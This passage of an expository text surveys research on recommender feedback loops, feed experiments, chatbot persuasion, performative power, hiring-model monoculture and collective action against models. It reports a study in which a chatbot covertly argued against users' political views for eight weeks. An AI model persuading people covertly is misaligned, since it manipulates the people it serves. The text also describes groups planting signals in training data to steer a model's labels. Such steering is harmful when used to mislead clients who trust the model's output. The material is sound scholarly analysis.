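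The evidence on whether recommender systems narrow what people see is mixed. In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues studied MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota, and found that users saw a slightly narrower range of films over time. But the range narrowed less for people who followed the recommendations than for people who ignored them, so the site may have slowed a narrowing that would have happened anyway. In *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, Rakova and Chowdhury object that this comparison left out everyone who followed the recommendations only sometimes.

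*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that the feed amplified messages from far-left friends by about 22% for far-left participants. There were only 51 such participants, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 43%. The feed also seemed to show these participants less from right-leaning friends, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Changing identity, and who supervises whom

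Rakova and Chowdhury worry most about systems misreading people. They want systems to allow for identity transitions, such as a divorce, a career change or a gender transition. They cite a survey of 283 transgender people who transitioned while using Facebook, which identified the kinds of data that caused problems for people who wanted to separate themselves from a past identity. People cannot undo their past clicks or viewing. Transitions are also rarely linear and may include pauses and reversals, so a system that waits for a consistent new pattern could go on misreading someone for a long time.

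They then ask who controls the feedback loop, using a framework from supervisory control, the study of how people oversee automated systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. A human supervisor plans the task, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when something goes wrong and learns from the result.

Rakova and Chowdhury draw the recommender loop in two ways. In the first, the user supervises, with the recommendations as her display and her clicks as her controls. In the second, the model supervises, with her clicks as its display and the recommendations as its controls. They conclude that both drawings represent the loop adequately.

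This symmetry is less revealing than it looks, since we could draw any two things that affect each other in both ways. The list of a supervisor's tasks is more useful. A user can monitor her recommendations and learn from them, but she usually can't set the system's goal, and often she can intervene only by clicking on something else. The company, not the model, sets that goal, which gives the company a kind of power that a diagram of one user and one model leaves out.

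### Barrier-to-exit, step by step

An analyst can calculate barrier-to-exit, Rakova and Chowdhury's proxy for the effort of getting a change in taste noticed, from a user's ratings:

1. For each period and category, multiply each rating by how well the item fits the category, and add up the results. For example, if she gives 5 stars to a film that scores 0.8 for horror and 3 stars to one that scores 0.5, her revealed preference for horror is 5 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.5 = 5.5.
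2. For each category, take the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of her recent values. The upper threshold is the mean plus two standard deviations, and the lower threshold is the mean minus two. Average each threshold across all categories.
3. Find a stretch in which her value for one category goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one.
4. Add up the values between the two crossings. The total is the barrier-to-exit for that change.

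Suppose the thresholds stay at 22 and 4, and her monthly values for horror are 25, 18, 14, 9 and 2. She crosses the upper threshold in the first month and the lower one in the last, so her barrier-to-exit is 18 + 14 + 9 = 41. If she had gone from 25 to 9 to 2, it would have been only 9. (Rakova and Chowdhury's formula, as written, also includes the values at the crossings, which would make the first total 68. The calculation here follows a later version by Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*.)

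Rakova and Chowdhury argue that a system with a lower score makes it easier for people to change their preferences. They suggest showing users their own scores and letting them adjust the thresholds, which would add a balancing loop. They demonstrated the measure on one MovieLens user and 16 tags, such as "dystopia" and "time travel".

The calculation uses only ratings, not the recommendations that users saw, which MovieLens didn't publish. Someone who gradually lost interest in horror while borrowing films from a library, with no recommender, could also score 41. The measure therefore measures how gradually a person's ratings changed, whether or not a system slowed the change. Rakova and Chowdhury recognise that a full measurement would need to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

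It can also leave out the people with the worst problem. A user who keeps getting horror films, gives up and goes on watching them never drops below the lower threshold, so she gets no score. And because the thresholds are averages across all categories, someone with a modest interest in a niche category may never rise above the upper threshold.

### Twenty years of Amazon book ratings

Predictable customers are more profitable, so a company might gradually make it harder for people to change their tastes. Rystrøm used the measure to test this suspicion on about 51 million book ratings that some 15 million people left on Amazon between 1998 and 2018.

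Most of these people had rated too few books for the measure to work. About 350,000 had more than 20 ratings, and only about 50,000 of those had changed their preferences in the way the measure requires. Among these 50,000, barrier-to-exit rose by 1.8% a year, which compounds to about 43% over twenty years (1.018^20 ≈ 1.43).

Ratings are a poor stand-in for how people use Amazon. Its recommendations probably depend mainly on what people browse and buy, and customers write reviews largely to help other shoppers. The users in the filtered data had made 43 ratings on average, against about 740 for the average MovieLens user. These 50,000 users were also far from typical customers, making up only about 0.3% of the 15 million users. Rystrøm gives the figure as about 0.1% of the total, which seems to be a share of the ratings.

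The sum also rises with activity, because someone who rates more books has more to add up. In Rystrøm's results, doubling the number of ratings during a change was associated with a barrier about 53% higher. The analysis controls for the number of ratings, so the 43% doesn't simply reflect people rating more books. But a slower exit usually contains more ratings, so the control also removes part of what the measure is supposed to detect. Most of the remaining growth must then come from higher ratings or from books that fit the category more closely. More generous reviewers could produce some of it without any change in the recommendations.

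The study also had no comparison with a bookshop without a recommender, and it had few observations from the early years. Rystrøm concludes that it provides no "smoking gun" for manipulation, which seems right. The result is a reason to examine Amazon's own data, which would include the recommendations it made and what people did next.

### Experiments on real feeds

Experiments that randomly give some people a different feed can separate a system's influence from changes that would have happened anyway. The clearest evidence of misreading comes from an experiment that backfired. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform's attempt to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform showed some users more videos of celebrities telling them to get some rest. Compared with the control group, their late-night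 use rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the platform's data. The platform had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users, so it had little evidence that those users liked them. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the system then showed them more celebrity videos. This is another example of the selective labels problem, with the sleep campaign serving the same purpose as the bank's random loans. The platform's logs support this explanation, but it is hard to rule out that the campaign created some of the interest it appeared to reveal.

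Political experiments come closer to testing whether feeds change people's minds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The experiment ran for about seven weeks in 2023.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of the group to the 55th. For example, the share with a positive view of Ukraine's president was 7.4 percentage points lower. Switching had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties. Among people who had already been using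 the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

The accounts that people followed may explain the difference. Users who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 60% higher in these feeds than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use therefore doesn't return to her earlier feed.

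This is more convincing evidence of a barrier to exit than the Amazon ratings, because the researchers assigned the feeds at random. But it still relies on comparing participants who had chosen the chronological feed before the study, only 24% of the total, with those who hadn't. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups might react differently for reasons the researchers couldn't measure.

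The result also helps explain earlier experiments. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and found no effect on their political attitudes. They tested the effect of turning the algorithm off for existing users, which may be weak evidence of how it affected those users when they first started using it. The finding therefore may not show that feed algorithms don't matter, as some people concluded.

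Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether different ranking algorithms could do some good. For six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some saw more posts that showed compassion or curiosity, for instance, and others saw extra news from a range of outlets. Participants rated their own party and the opposing one from 0 to 100. Across all the new rankings, the gap between the two ratings shrank by about 1.5 points, which would undo two and a half years of growth at the recent rate of about 0.6 points a year. An earlier experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues reduced the gap by 2.1 points in ten days.

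These effects are real but small. On Stray and colleagues' broader index of hostility between the parties, the change was 0.03 standard deviations. They expect a larger change if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, since the extension worked only on desktop computers and people who write posts had no reason to write differently.

All of these experiments share the second limitation. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that people felt worse about their political opponents after reading posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking than after reading posts from a chronological feed. If such posts also get more attention, writers will produce more of them. Comparing two groups on the same platform can't detect the effect of this increase, because everyone, including the control group, will see the additional posts.

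None of the experiments directly measured how hard it is to change one's mind, although companies could do so. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix with about a million users in each of eight groups. Each group saw more of one kind of programme, such as films or unscripted shows. A company could do the same for a few months, then stop and record how long each person's recommendations and viewing took to return to normal. If the recommendations lagged behind the viewing, the system's estimates of people's tastes would be out of date. If neither returned to normal even after the company had reset people's records, their tastes would probably have changed.

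### Chatbots that argue

A feed can influence people only through what it selects, but a chatbot can argue with them. The human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) included four world debating champions. According to Tadepalli's summary of the result in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), AI moved people's views on policy about 5 points more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did.

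People in such studies agree to have a conversation about a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

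The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The open conversation was more persuasive, more likely because it contained more argument than because the chatbot was honest. It was entirely about economic policy, which people rarely discuss with a chatbot unprompted. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people are persuaded less when they know that a chatbot intends to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also found, in two studies with 3,208 people, that a short warning offers some protection.

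Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. Tadepalli likewise finds no sign of AI's persuasive power in real politics. This is reassuring about the case they tested, one policy over eight weeks, but less so about subjects people bring up constantly, such as their health or their marriage, where a biased chatbot would have many more chances to argue.

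### Bias that passes between people and AI

A chatbot or classifier may influence people without anyone intending it to. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot examined this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). In one task, people judged whether groups of faces were mostly happy or mostly sad. Their answers leaned slightly towards "sad". An AI system trained on these answers leaned further in the same direction, and people who then worked with it became more biased.

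A model can exaggerate the bias in its data. Suppose 55 of 100 people call an ambiguous group of faces sad. A model that has to give one answer, and is trained to match as many people's answers as possible, will output "sad" every time, even though only 55% of people chose it.

Glickman and Sharot found that the bias grew more when people worked with AI than with other people, partly because the AI was more biased and partly because of how people regarded it. They also found that accurate AI improved people's judgement, so people's openness to AI's influence can also help them.

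In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) offers one reason why people defer to AI. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who disagreed. Some believed the partner was a person and others believed it was a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino proposes that people see little point in arguing with something whose opinions they think are fixed.

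Neither set of experiments shows that biased AI can change deeply held beliefs, because few people care much about when strangers exercise or how sad a group of faces looks. The mechanism is more worrying for small judgements that people make many times a day, such as which of two CVs looks more professional. If an employer trained its next model on such judgements, that model would learn partly from the previous model's bias.

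### What does self-determination require?

Parents, friends, schools and advertisers all shape what people want. A chronological feed does too, since it favours whoever posts most often. If self-determination meant having preferences that nothing had influenced, nobody would have it. Rakova and Chowdhury propose that AI systems should inform people's efforts to make sense of themselves without interfering, but this is hard to apply to a recommender, because any list that puts one item first both informs and interferes to some degree.

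One answer is to judge an influence by how it works. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. On this view, the chatbot that openly moved opinion by 21 points may have interfered less with people's self-determination than the one that covertly moved it by 1 point. The distinction works less well for feeds, because an algorithm that promotes conservative posts does not itself present reasons or false claims, although the posts may contain both.

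The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested a different test in 1971. Roughly, people act freely when the desire that moves them is one they want to be moved by. The users who stayed up watching celebrities tell them to go to sleep evidently wanted to watch, and Luo and colleagues describe the platform as having improved the match between users and videos. But many of those users may have wished they didn't want to watch. The platform can't tell this from viewing figures, but it could learn something about it by asking people the next morning whether they were glad they had stayed up.

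One objection is that an influence can also change what people approve of. If a feed slowly makes someone more conservative, she will probably endorse her new views. Another philosopher, John Christman, therefore argued in 1991 that we should ask whether she would have resisted the process if she had been aware of it. This is a better test for gradual change, though her answer may depend on whether she likes her new views.

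*Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021) takes the more radical position that complex human behaviour cannot, in principle, be predicted precisely. If so, no company can know in advance who someone will become. Companies can still act as if they knew, because a crude prediction is enough for a bank to refuse someone a loan or for a platform to stop showing them comedies. Even an accurate prediction doesn't take away anyone's freedom by itself. A friend who knows exactly what you will order in a restaurant doesn't stop you from ordering something else, but a friend who also wrote the menu could limit your choices.

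It is often easier to judge whether people can revise their preferences than whether those preferences were authentic to begin with, but hard cases remain. To restore users' feeds from before the algorithm, X would have to remove accounts they had chosen to follow. A defender of the algorithm could reasonably call that paternalistic, and a critic could reasonably reply that many users would never have followed those accounts without the algorithm. X could instead show people which accounts they found through its recommendations and let them decide which to keep, so that nobody would have to judge which of their preferences were authentic.

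However, making change as easy as possible isn't always best for people. Someone who has given up gambling might click on a betting video one bad night, and would be better off if the system were slow to change its recommendations. The same person might want it to respond at once to a new interest in cooking. Letting users adjust the thresholds themselves, as Rakova and Chowdhury suggest, would allow for both, but a platform that earns more the longer people watch has little reason to offer this.

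## The power to steer a population

How easily users could leave a platform for a rival affects both whether it has to give them control over their recommendations and what effect its predictions have. Suppose a man's neighbour predicts that he will default on his mortgage. Even if the neighbour is right, the prediction changes nothing. If the only bank in town predicts the same thing, it may raise his interest rate and so help to cause the default. If twenty similar banks compete for his business and only one makes the prediction, he can borrow from another. The predictions could be equally accurate, but they differ in how many people they affect and whether those people have an alternative.

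### A measure of power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure a firm's power by how much people would change if the firm changed its algorithm. Performative power is the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause by switching from its current algorithm to any other it could use:

P = max over f of (1/n) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here n is the number of people, z(u) is person u's data under the current algorithm, and z_f(u) is what that person's data would be under algorithm f. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over the randomness in how people respond.

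Suppose three people make videos for a platform. The platform could start to favour videos of at least 15 minutes, or videos of at most 9 minutes.

| Creator | Length now | If it favours 15 minutes or more | If it favours 9 minutes or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 15 | 9 |
| Ben | 11 | 15 | 9 |
| Cleo | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Average change | | 3 | 1 |

If these are the platform's only options, its performative power over video length is 3 minutes. It has this power even if it never uses it. The formula counts every change as positive, so an algorithm that made Ana's videos 5 minutes longer and Ben's 5 minutes shorter would also count as power, although the average length would stay the same.

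Neither rule affects Cleo, whose videos already satisfy the first and who won't cut them enough to satisfy the second. If the platform could set a separate target for each creator, it might get Cleo to make 25-minute videos, which would raise its power to about 4.7 minutes. Hardt and colleagues prove, in a simple model, that a firm has the most power when it can fully personalise its decisions.

Regulators often judge a firm's power by its market share, or by how far it can raise prices above its costs. Neither measure suits a free service whose users can open an account with a rival in a minute. Measuring performative power doesn't require a regulator to decide which firms belong to the market. An overlooked competitor would still affect the measurement, because users who can easily leave have less reason to adapt.

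### Outside options and competition

In the earlier example of gaming, a loan was worth £500 to an applicant and each extra point of credit score cost £10, so the bank could get people to raise their scores by up to 50 points. Suppose a credit union makes everyone an offer worth £300. The bank's loan is worth only £200 more, so nobody will raise their score by more than 20 points to get it. If the credit union's offer were as good as the bank's, nobody would raise their score at all to get the bank's loan.

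Hardt and colleagues prove that, in this kind of model,

P ≤ 2 × L × surplus

where the surplus is how much more the firm's service is worth than the best alternative, and L is the most that a person's data can change for each pound spent. In the example L is 0.1 points, so the credit union's offer lowers the limit from 100 points to 40. The 2 is there because someone who has already moved 50 points to satisfy the current rule might move 50 points the other way under a new one.

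Competition can remove a firm's power altogether. Suppose two banks offer identical loans and every applicant picks the bank with the lower threshold. The banks undercut each other until neither can go lower without making a loss. If one bank then raised its threshold, its applicants would go to the other and nobody's data would change, so each bank has a performative power of zero. In a similar result from economics, two sellers of identical goods are enough to push the price down to cost.

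This result holds only if people can switch freely between services that are perfect substitutes. That is plausible for some loans, but less so for a social network that all of someone's friends use. Even if each bank has zero power, applicants are still under pressure to reach the common threshold. If both banks raised it together, perhaps because the same investors owned them, applicants would have to meet the higher threshold.

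### Learning and steering

A bank with enough power can improve its predictions by changing its borrowers, as in the earlier example where higher interest rates lowered its loss by causing more defaults. We can split the error a firm will have after introducing a new model into two parts:

error after the switch = error on today's population + (error on the new population − error on today's population)

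A firm that learns reduces the first part, and one that steers also tries to reduce the part in brackets. For example, a video platform could reward creators for making very similar videos each week, because their audiences would then be easier to predict.

A firm's power limits how much it can gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that the error of a firm that only learns is at most 4kP higher than that of a firm that also steers, where P is the firm's power and k is the most its error can change per unit of change in the data. If the video platform's power is 3 minutes, and a one-minute change in a video's length can change its error by at most 0.01, steering can lower its error by at most 0.12. A firm with no power gains nothing by steering and has to take the population as it is, much as a small wheat farmer has to take the market price.

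A population can change even if no firm can steer it. If ten equal firms share users at random, each has a tenth of a monopolist's power. As the number of firms grows, they approach a stable point where each has the best model for the population their models have jointly produced. In the loan example, many small lenders learning from the same credit records would still drive defaults up to 60%. Breaking up a monopoly might therefore end deliberate steering without ending the feedback loop.

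### How far can a search engine move clicks?

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its search results, often by several places, and shown its own in eye-catching boxes. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. The dispute was partly about how much traffic such changes can redirect. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) found a way to measure this without Google's cooperation.

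They recruited 85 people to install a Chrome extension. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension chose an arrangement at random before the page appeared. It left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid the adverts or shopping boxes, sometimes with a swap as well. This took around 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. If someone repeated a search, they got the same arrangement again. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms. Between September 2023 and January 2024 it collected 45,625 usable clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

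Google's first result got 43% of clicks in its usual place, 24% when it swapped places with the second result, and about 16% when it swapped with the third. In searches that also bring up a shopping box, moving the first result down one place and adding boxes and adverts reduced its clicks by 66% in total.

The fall of 27 points is a lower bound on Google's performative power over clicks on its first result, because Google could make much larger changes, such as moving the result to the fifth page. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also apply this idea to a price-comparison site. In their hypothetical example, 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, 70% of those click while the site is among the top two results, and a demotion combined with boxes and adverts removes 53% of those clicks. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic.

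Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks. If a search engine judged its ranking by clicks, nearly any of these orders could therefore seem correct. This is again the problem of the stable but misleading model. Google's ranking wasn't arbitrary, though, since its first choice got more clicks in the top position than other results did when placed there.

The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone, although the Commission had reported a similar effect in the UK for a drop of two places. The Bing figures come from only about 600 searches. A bigger limitation is that each change lasted for a single search. If Google permanently put worse results first, people might learn to scroll further or try another search engine, which would reduce Google's power. An experiment on Bing that featured in the Commission's case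 ended after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

Later work suggests that feeds can have a lot of leverage too. Luo and colleagues calculate that the sleep campaign that backfired on a short-video platform altered at most one in 400 recommendations. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) takes the experiment on X's feed as evidence that platforms can shift opinions, and models a platform that only chooses whose posts each user sees. Users in the model learn from their feeds about the world and about what other people think, so the platform can make collective action more or less likely without altering any posts.

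Outsiders still find such effects hard to measure. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) notes that platforms routinely run large experiments on their users but usually don't disclose them, while independent researchers have little capacity to run their own.

### One screening model, many employers

Competition helps a rejected applicant only if the next firm might judge them differently. Many employers buy screening software from the same few vendors, and by May 2023 over 60% of the hundred largest US companies used one vendor, HireVue. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many organisations relying on the same or similar algorithms, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models employers choosing between their own judgement and a vendor's ranking that is more accurate but identical for every customer. *Picking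 on the Same Person* (2022) predicts that a person will more often get the same decision everywhere when systems share components, even if the systems aren't identical.

Suppose 10,000 people each apply to ten employers, and each employer's software rejects 41.8% of them.

| Screening | Chance that all ten employers reject a person | People rejected everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent models | 0.418¹⁰ ≈ 0.016% | about 2 |
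| One shared model | 41.8% | 4,180 |

Every employer rejects 4,180 people in both cases, so an audit of any one of them would find no difference.

Real systems fall between these extremes. The 41.8% average rejection rate comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed pymetrics' records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics is a vendor whose models score applicants on how they play online games. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, or 400 in 10,000. Even if each model rejected half of its applicants, ten independent models would reject only about 10 in 10,000 from all ten.

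Most of these employers used different models, but the models drew on the same information. Twelve of the games were the same for every job, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone for most of a year. A rejection here means a recommendation to the employer, but with an average of 2,404 applications per position, recruiters were unlikely to look at the people the software had turned down.

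Complete independence is an imperfect benchmark, because ten careful employers who tested for a skill the job requires would also reject many of the same people. Bommasani and colleagues checked the benchmark against an earlier experiment, in which other researchers sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment were no more concentrated than chance would predict. But those researchers had tried to make the applicants equally appealing, so the companies had few strong or weak candidates to agree about. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the 4% comes from using one vendor and how much from real differences between applicants.

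The researchers also had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. However, when the researchers limited people to jobs similar to those they had applied for, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

Separately built systems can also fail on the same cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial services from several companies. On one set of spoken commands, Microsoft's system got 22% wrong, IBM's 26% and Google's 47%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on 2.7% of the commands, but they all failed on 12.9%. Humans aren't independent judges either, since dermatologists looking at images of skin disease were even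 more likely than the models to be right or wrong about the same images.

#### Does a shared model leave more people without work?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that sharing a hiring model doesn't leave more people without jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will end up without a job whether the firms share a model or not. A candidate whom the first firm ranks second may well get the next job, because the first choice is no longer available. On this view, independent screening would get more people past the first stage without creating more jobs.

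This argument holds for a fixed number of jobs but applies less well to lending. A bank can lend to everyone it expects to make a profit on, so a second opinion can lead to a loan that nobody would otherwise have made. The argument also covers only one round of hiring. Over several years, a shared model might reject the same ten people every time, and their growing employment gaps could count against them. Different models would be more likely to spread the rejections across more people.

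Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared model tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate over uncertain ones, so employers learn less. This is the selective labels problem across a whole market. They suggest that combining many algorithms into one could solve it, but aren't sure this is feasible. They also see an advantage in monoculture, because discrimination may be easier to find and fix in one model than in ninety.

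### Workday and the applicants it may have scored

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, tests how far a software vendor is responsible for rejections at many employers. The plaintiff alleges that Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join an age-discrimination claim, and over 15,000 have done so. The court has also let claims under California law proceed because Workday is based there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

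On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and reject broader class actions over race, sex, age and disability, according to court filings reported in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says the broader classes could include millions of people. Part of its reply amounts to denying that there is a monoculture. It says two different companies built the three disputed features, each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and recruiters at those employers choose whom to reject.

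Workday also argues there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It adds that applicants describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This second point is weaker than it sounds, because most job applications end in rejection or silence. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer. But according to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include ages, and their expert gave no opinion on causation. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

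### Who chooses what a model looks for?

Even if Workday or pymetrics proved that its software rejected every racial group at the same rate, a critic could still ask who decided what a good candidate was, who kept the data and who was free to refuse the assessment. An employer using pymetrics picks at least 50 of its current staff to play a set of games, and pymetrics trains a model to distinguish their play from that of random people. "Good" therefore means something like "similar to the people the employer already chose". Pymetrics keeps the applicants' results, and applicants who don't want to play presumably have to look for work elsewhere. A fairness metric only compares how a model treats different groups, so satisfying one would not change these arrangements.

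*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) takes this kind of structural approach. It considers all the routes a person might take to a job, a loan or medical care, and treats a widely shared model as a bottleneck on many of them. Making the model more accurate doesn't open those routes to the people it still rejects. Employers also have a practical reason to rely on a shared model, since few could afford to build their own.

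The main reply is that measurement can shift power. Under US guidelines, a hiring process may deserve investigation if it selects one group at less than four fifths of the rate for the most-selected group and the gap is statistically significant. Across all its jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from White people, a ratio of 0.90, which passes this test. The company's own earlier analysis had also found no problem in the aggregate. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions had received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. An ordinary fairness metric thus gives applicants and regulators an argument they didn't have before.

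But the researchers could do this only because pymetrics agreed to provide the data without a right to veto the results. The search experiment didn't need Google's consent, but few systems' decisions are as visible to outsiders as search results. Measurement shifts power most reliably when someone can act on the result, as the European Commission could. Even then, an audit usually tests how well a model serves a goal the firm has already chosen. The critics are right that this leaves the choice of goal to the firm, though they would probably need audits to show that a different goal would work better.

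### What performative power leaves out

Performative power measures how much a platform can change people's behavior, not whether the change makes them better off. A platform that could get everyone to sleep an hour longer would have the same score as one that could get everyone to sleep an hour less. Hardt and colleagues treat power and harm as separate concepts and suggest using the measure to find markets that deserve a closer look.

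An average can also hide who has to change. The video platform would have the same score of 3 minutes if it made one creator add 9 minutes and left the other two alone. A measure based on changes in people's records may also miss people without recourse. If a bank would refuse a 23-year-old whatever she did, she has no reason to change her record, so the bank's measured power over her would be zero.

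State coercion fits the theory even less well. The formula could apply to a court or a benefits office, but the results about competition and outside options assume that people adapt to a firm because they want its service. A defendant can't choose a different court, and a parent who objected to the Dutch benefits office's risk model couldn't get the benefit from a competitor. An analyst who compared only versions of that model might also have found the office's power over parents' finances to be modest, because the harsh repayment rules would have been the same under every version.

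## Resistance, human review and law

A parent who can't get childcare benefit anywhere else may still be able to challenge the system that scores her. People outside the design team mostly challenge such systems by changing their data together, persuading an official to overrule a score, or going to court. Overruling a score changes one decision, but a coordinated change in the data can alter the model itself, and a court can strike down the policy that the model serves.

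### How a small group can steer a model

One person's data makes almost no difference to a model that learns from millions of records, but a group can have an effect if its members all change their data in the same way. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, describe how this works:

1. A share α of a platform's users forms a group, which researchers call a collective.
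2. The members agree on a signal, such as an unusual dash in their resumes, and on a target label, such as "database administrator".
3. Each member adds the signal to her data and, if she can, changes her label to the target.
4. The firm trains its model on the members' data mixed with everyone else's.
5. The group succeeds if the model then gives the target label to people who show the signal.

The main theorem limits how often the group can fail. If the firm trains the most accurate possible model, the failure rate is at most the number of non-members per member, times the share of ordinary records that already contain the signal, times a number for how strongly those records favour a different label. That number is at most 1. Even at 1, groups of the following sizes would succeed at least 90% of the time:

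| Ordinary records that contain the signal | Group size that is enough |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% of users |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% |

A rare signal helps because few other records contradict the members. If one ordinary resume in 1,000 contains the dash, a group that makes up 1% of applicants outnumbers the people who already use it by about ten to one.

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 resumes from a freelancing platform, with a language model that tags each resume with up to ten IT skills. When members could change both the text and the label, they controlled the model's output with less than 0.5% of the 25,000 training resumes. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the resumes that already had the target skill. The model then listed the skill for resumes with the dash, but didn't reliably rank it first.

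Real models are imperfect, which weakens the guarantee. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues corrected this part of their analysis in 2024. *Fairness for the People, by the People* (Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound for a related strategy. Under that bound, the model's imperfection hurts small groups more than large ones, and a group of 1% has no guarantee if the firm's model is optimal only for data that differs by 1% from the real data. A small group may still succeed without a guarantee, as the resume experiment shows.

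The experiment changed what the model associates with a dash but did not improve anyone's database skills. A client who trusted the tags could therefore hire the wrong person. A firm that noticed the trick could delete the dashes before its next training run, so the group's influence might not last.

Ben-Dov and colleagues use collective action to make a model fairer. Some members of a minority change their own labels from unfavourable to favourable, starting with those who most resemble majority members with favourable labels. In a toy example on the project's web page, *Minority Collective Action for User-Side Fairness*, changing six labels cut the gap in error rates between the groups by over 75%. On real datasets, the gap also shrank substantially with little loss of accuracy, and the benefit levelled off at about 30% participation.

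One of those datasets was COMPAS, where the label records whether a defendant reoffended. Defendants can't edit that record, just as borrowers can't edit a bank's record of their defaults. The method is more realistic on platforms where users supply the labels themselves, for instance by clicking on videos or listing their skills.

### Who gains and who pays

Several groups may try to steer the same model. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) had two groups plant signals in resumes. In some cases, groups that succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone succeeded only about 25% of the time when both acted. Groups can interfere with each other in this way without knowing that the other exists.

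*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to any number of groups. Wherever a group's signal appears, its altered records have to outweigh the opposing records of other groups and non-members. Groups help each other when they attach the same label to a signal and hinder each other when they attach different labels. A group can calculate a guarantee for itself even if it knows little about the others. The guarantees held for models the researchers trained on synthetic and US Census data.

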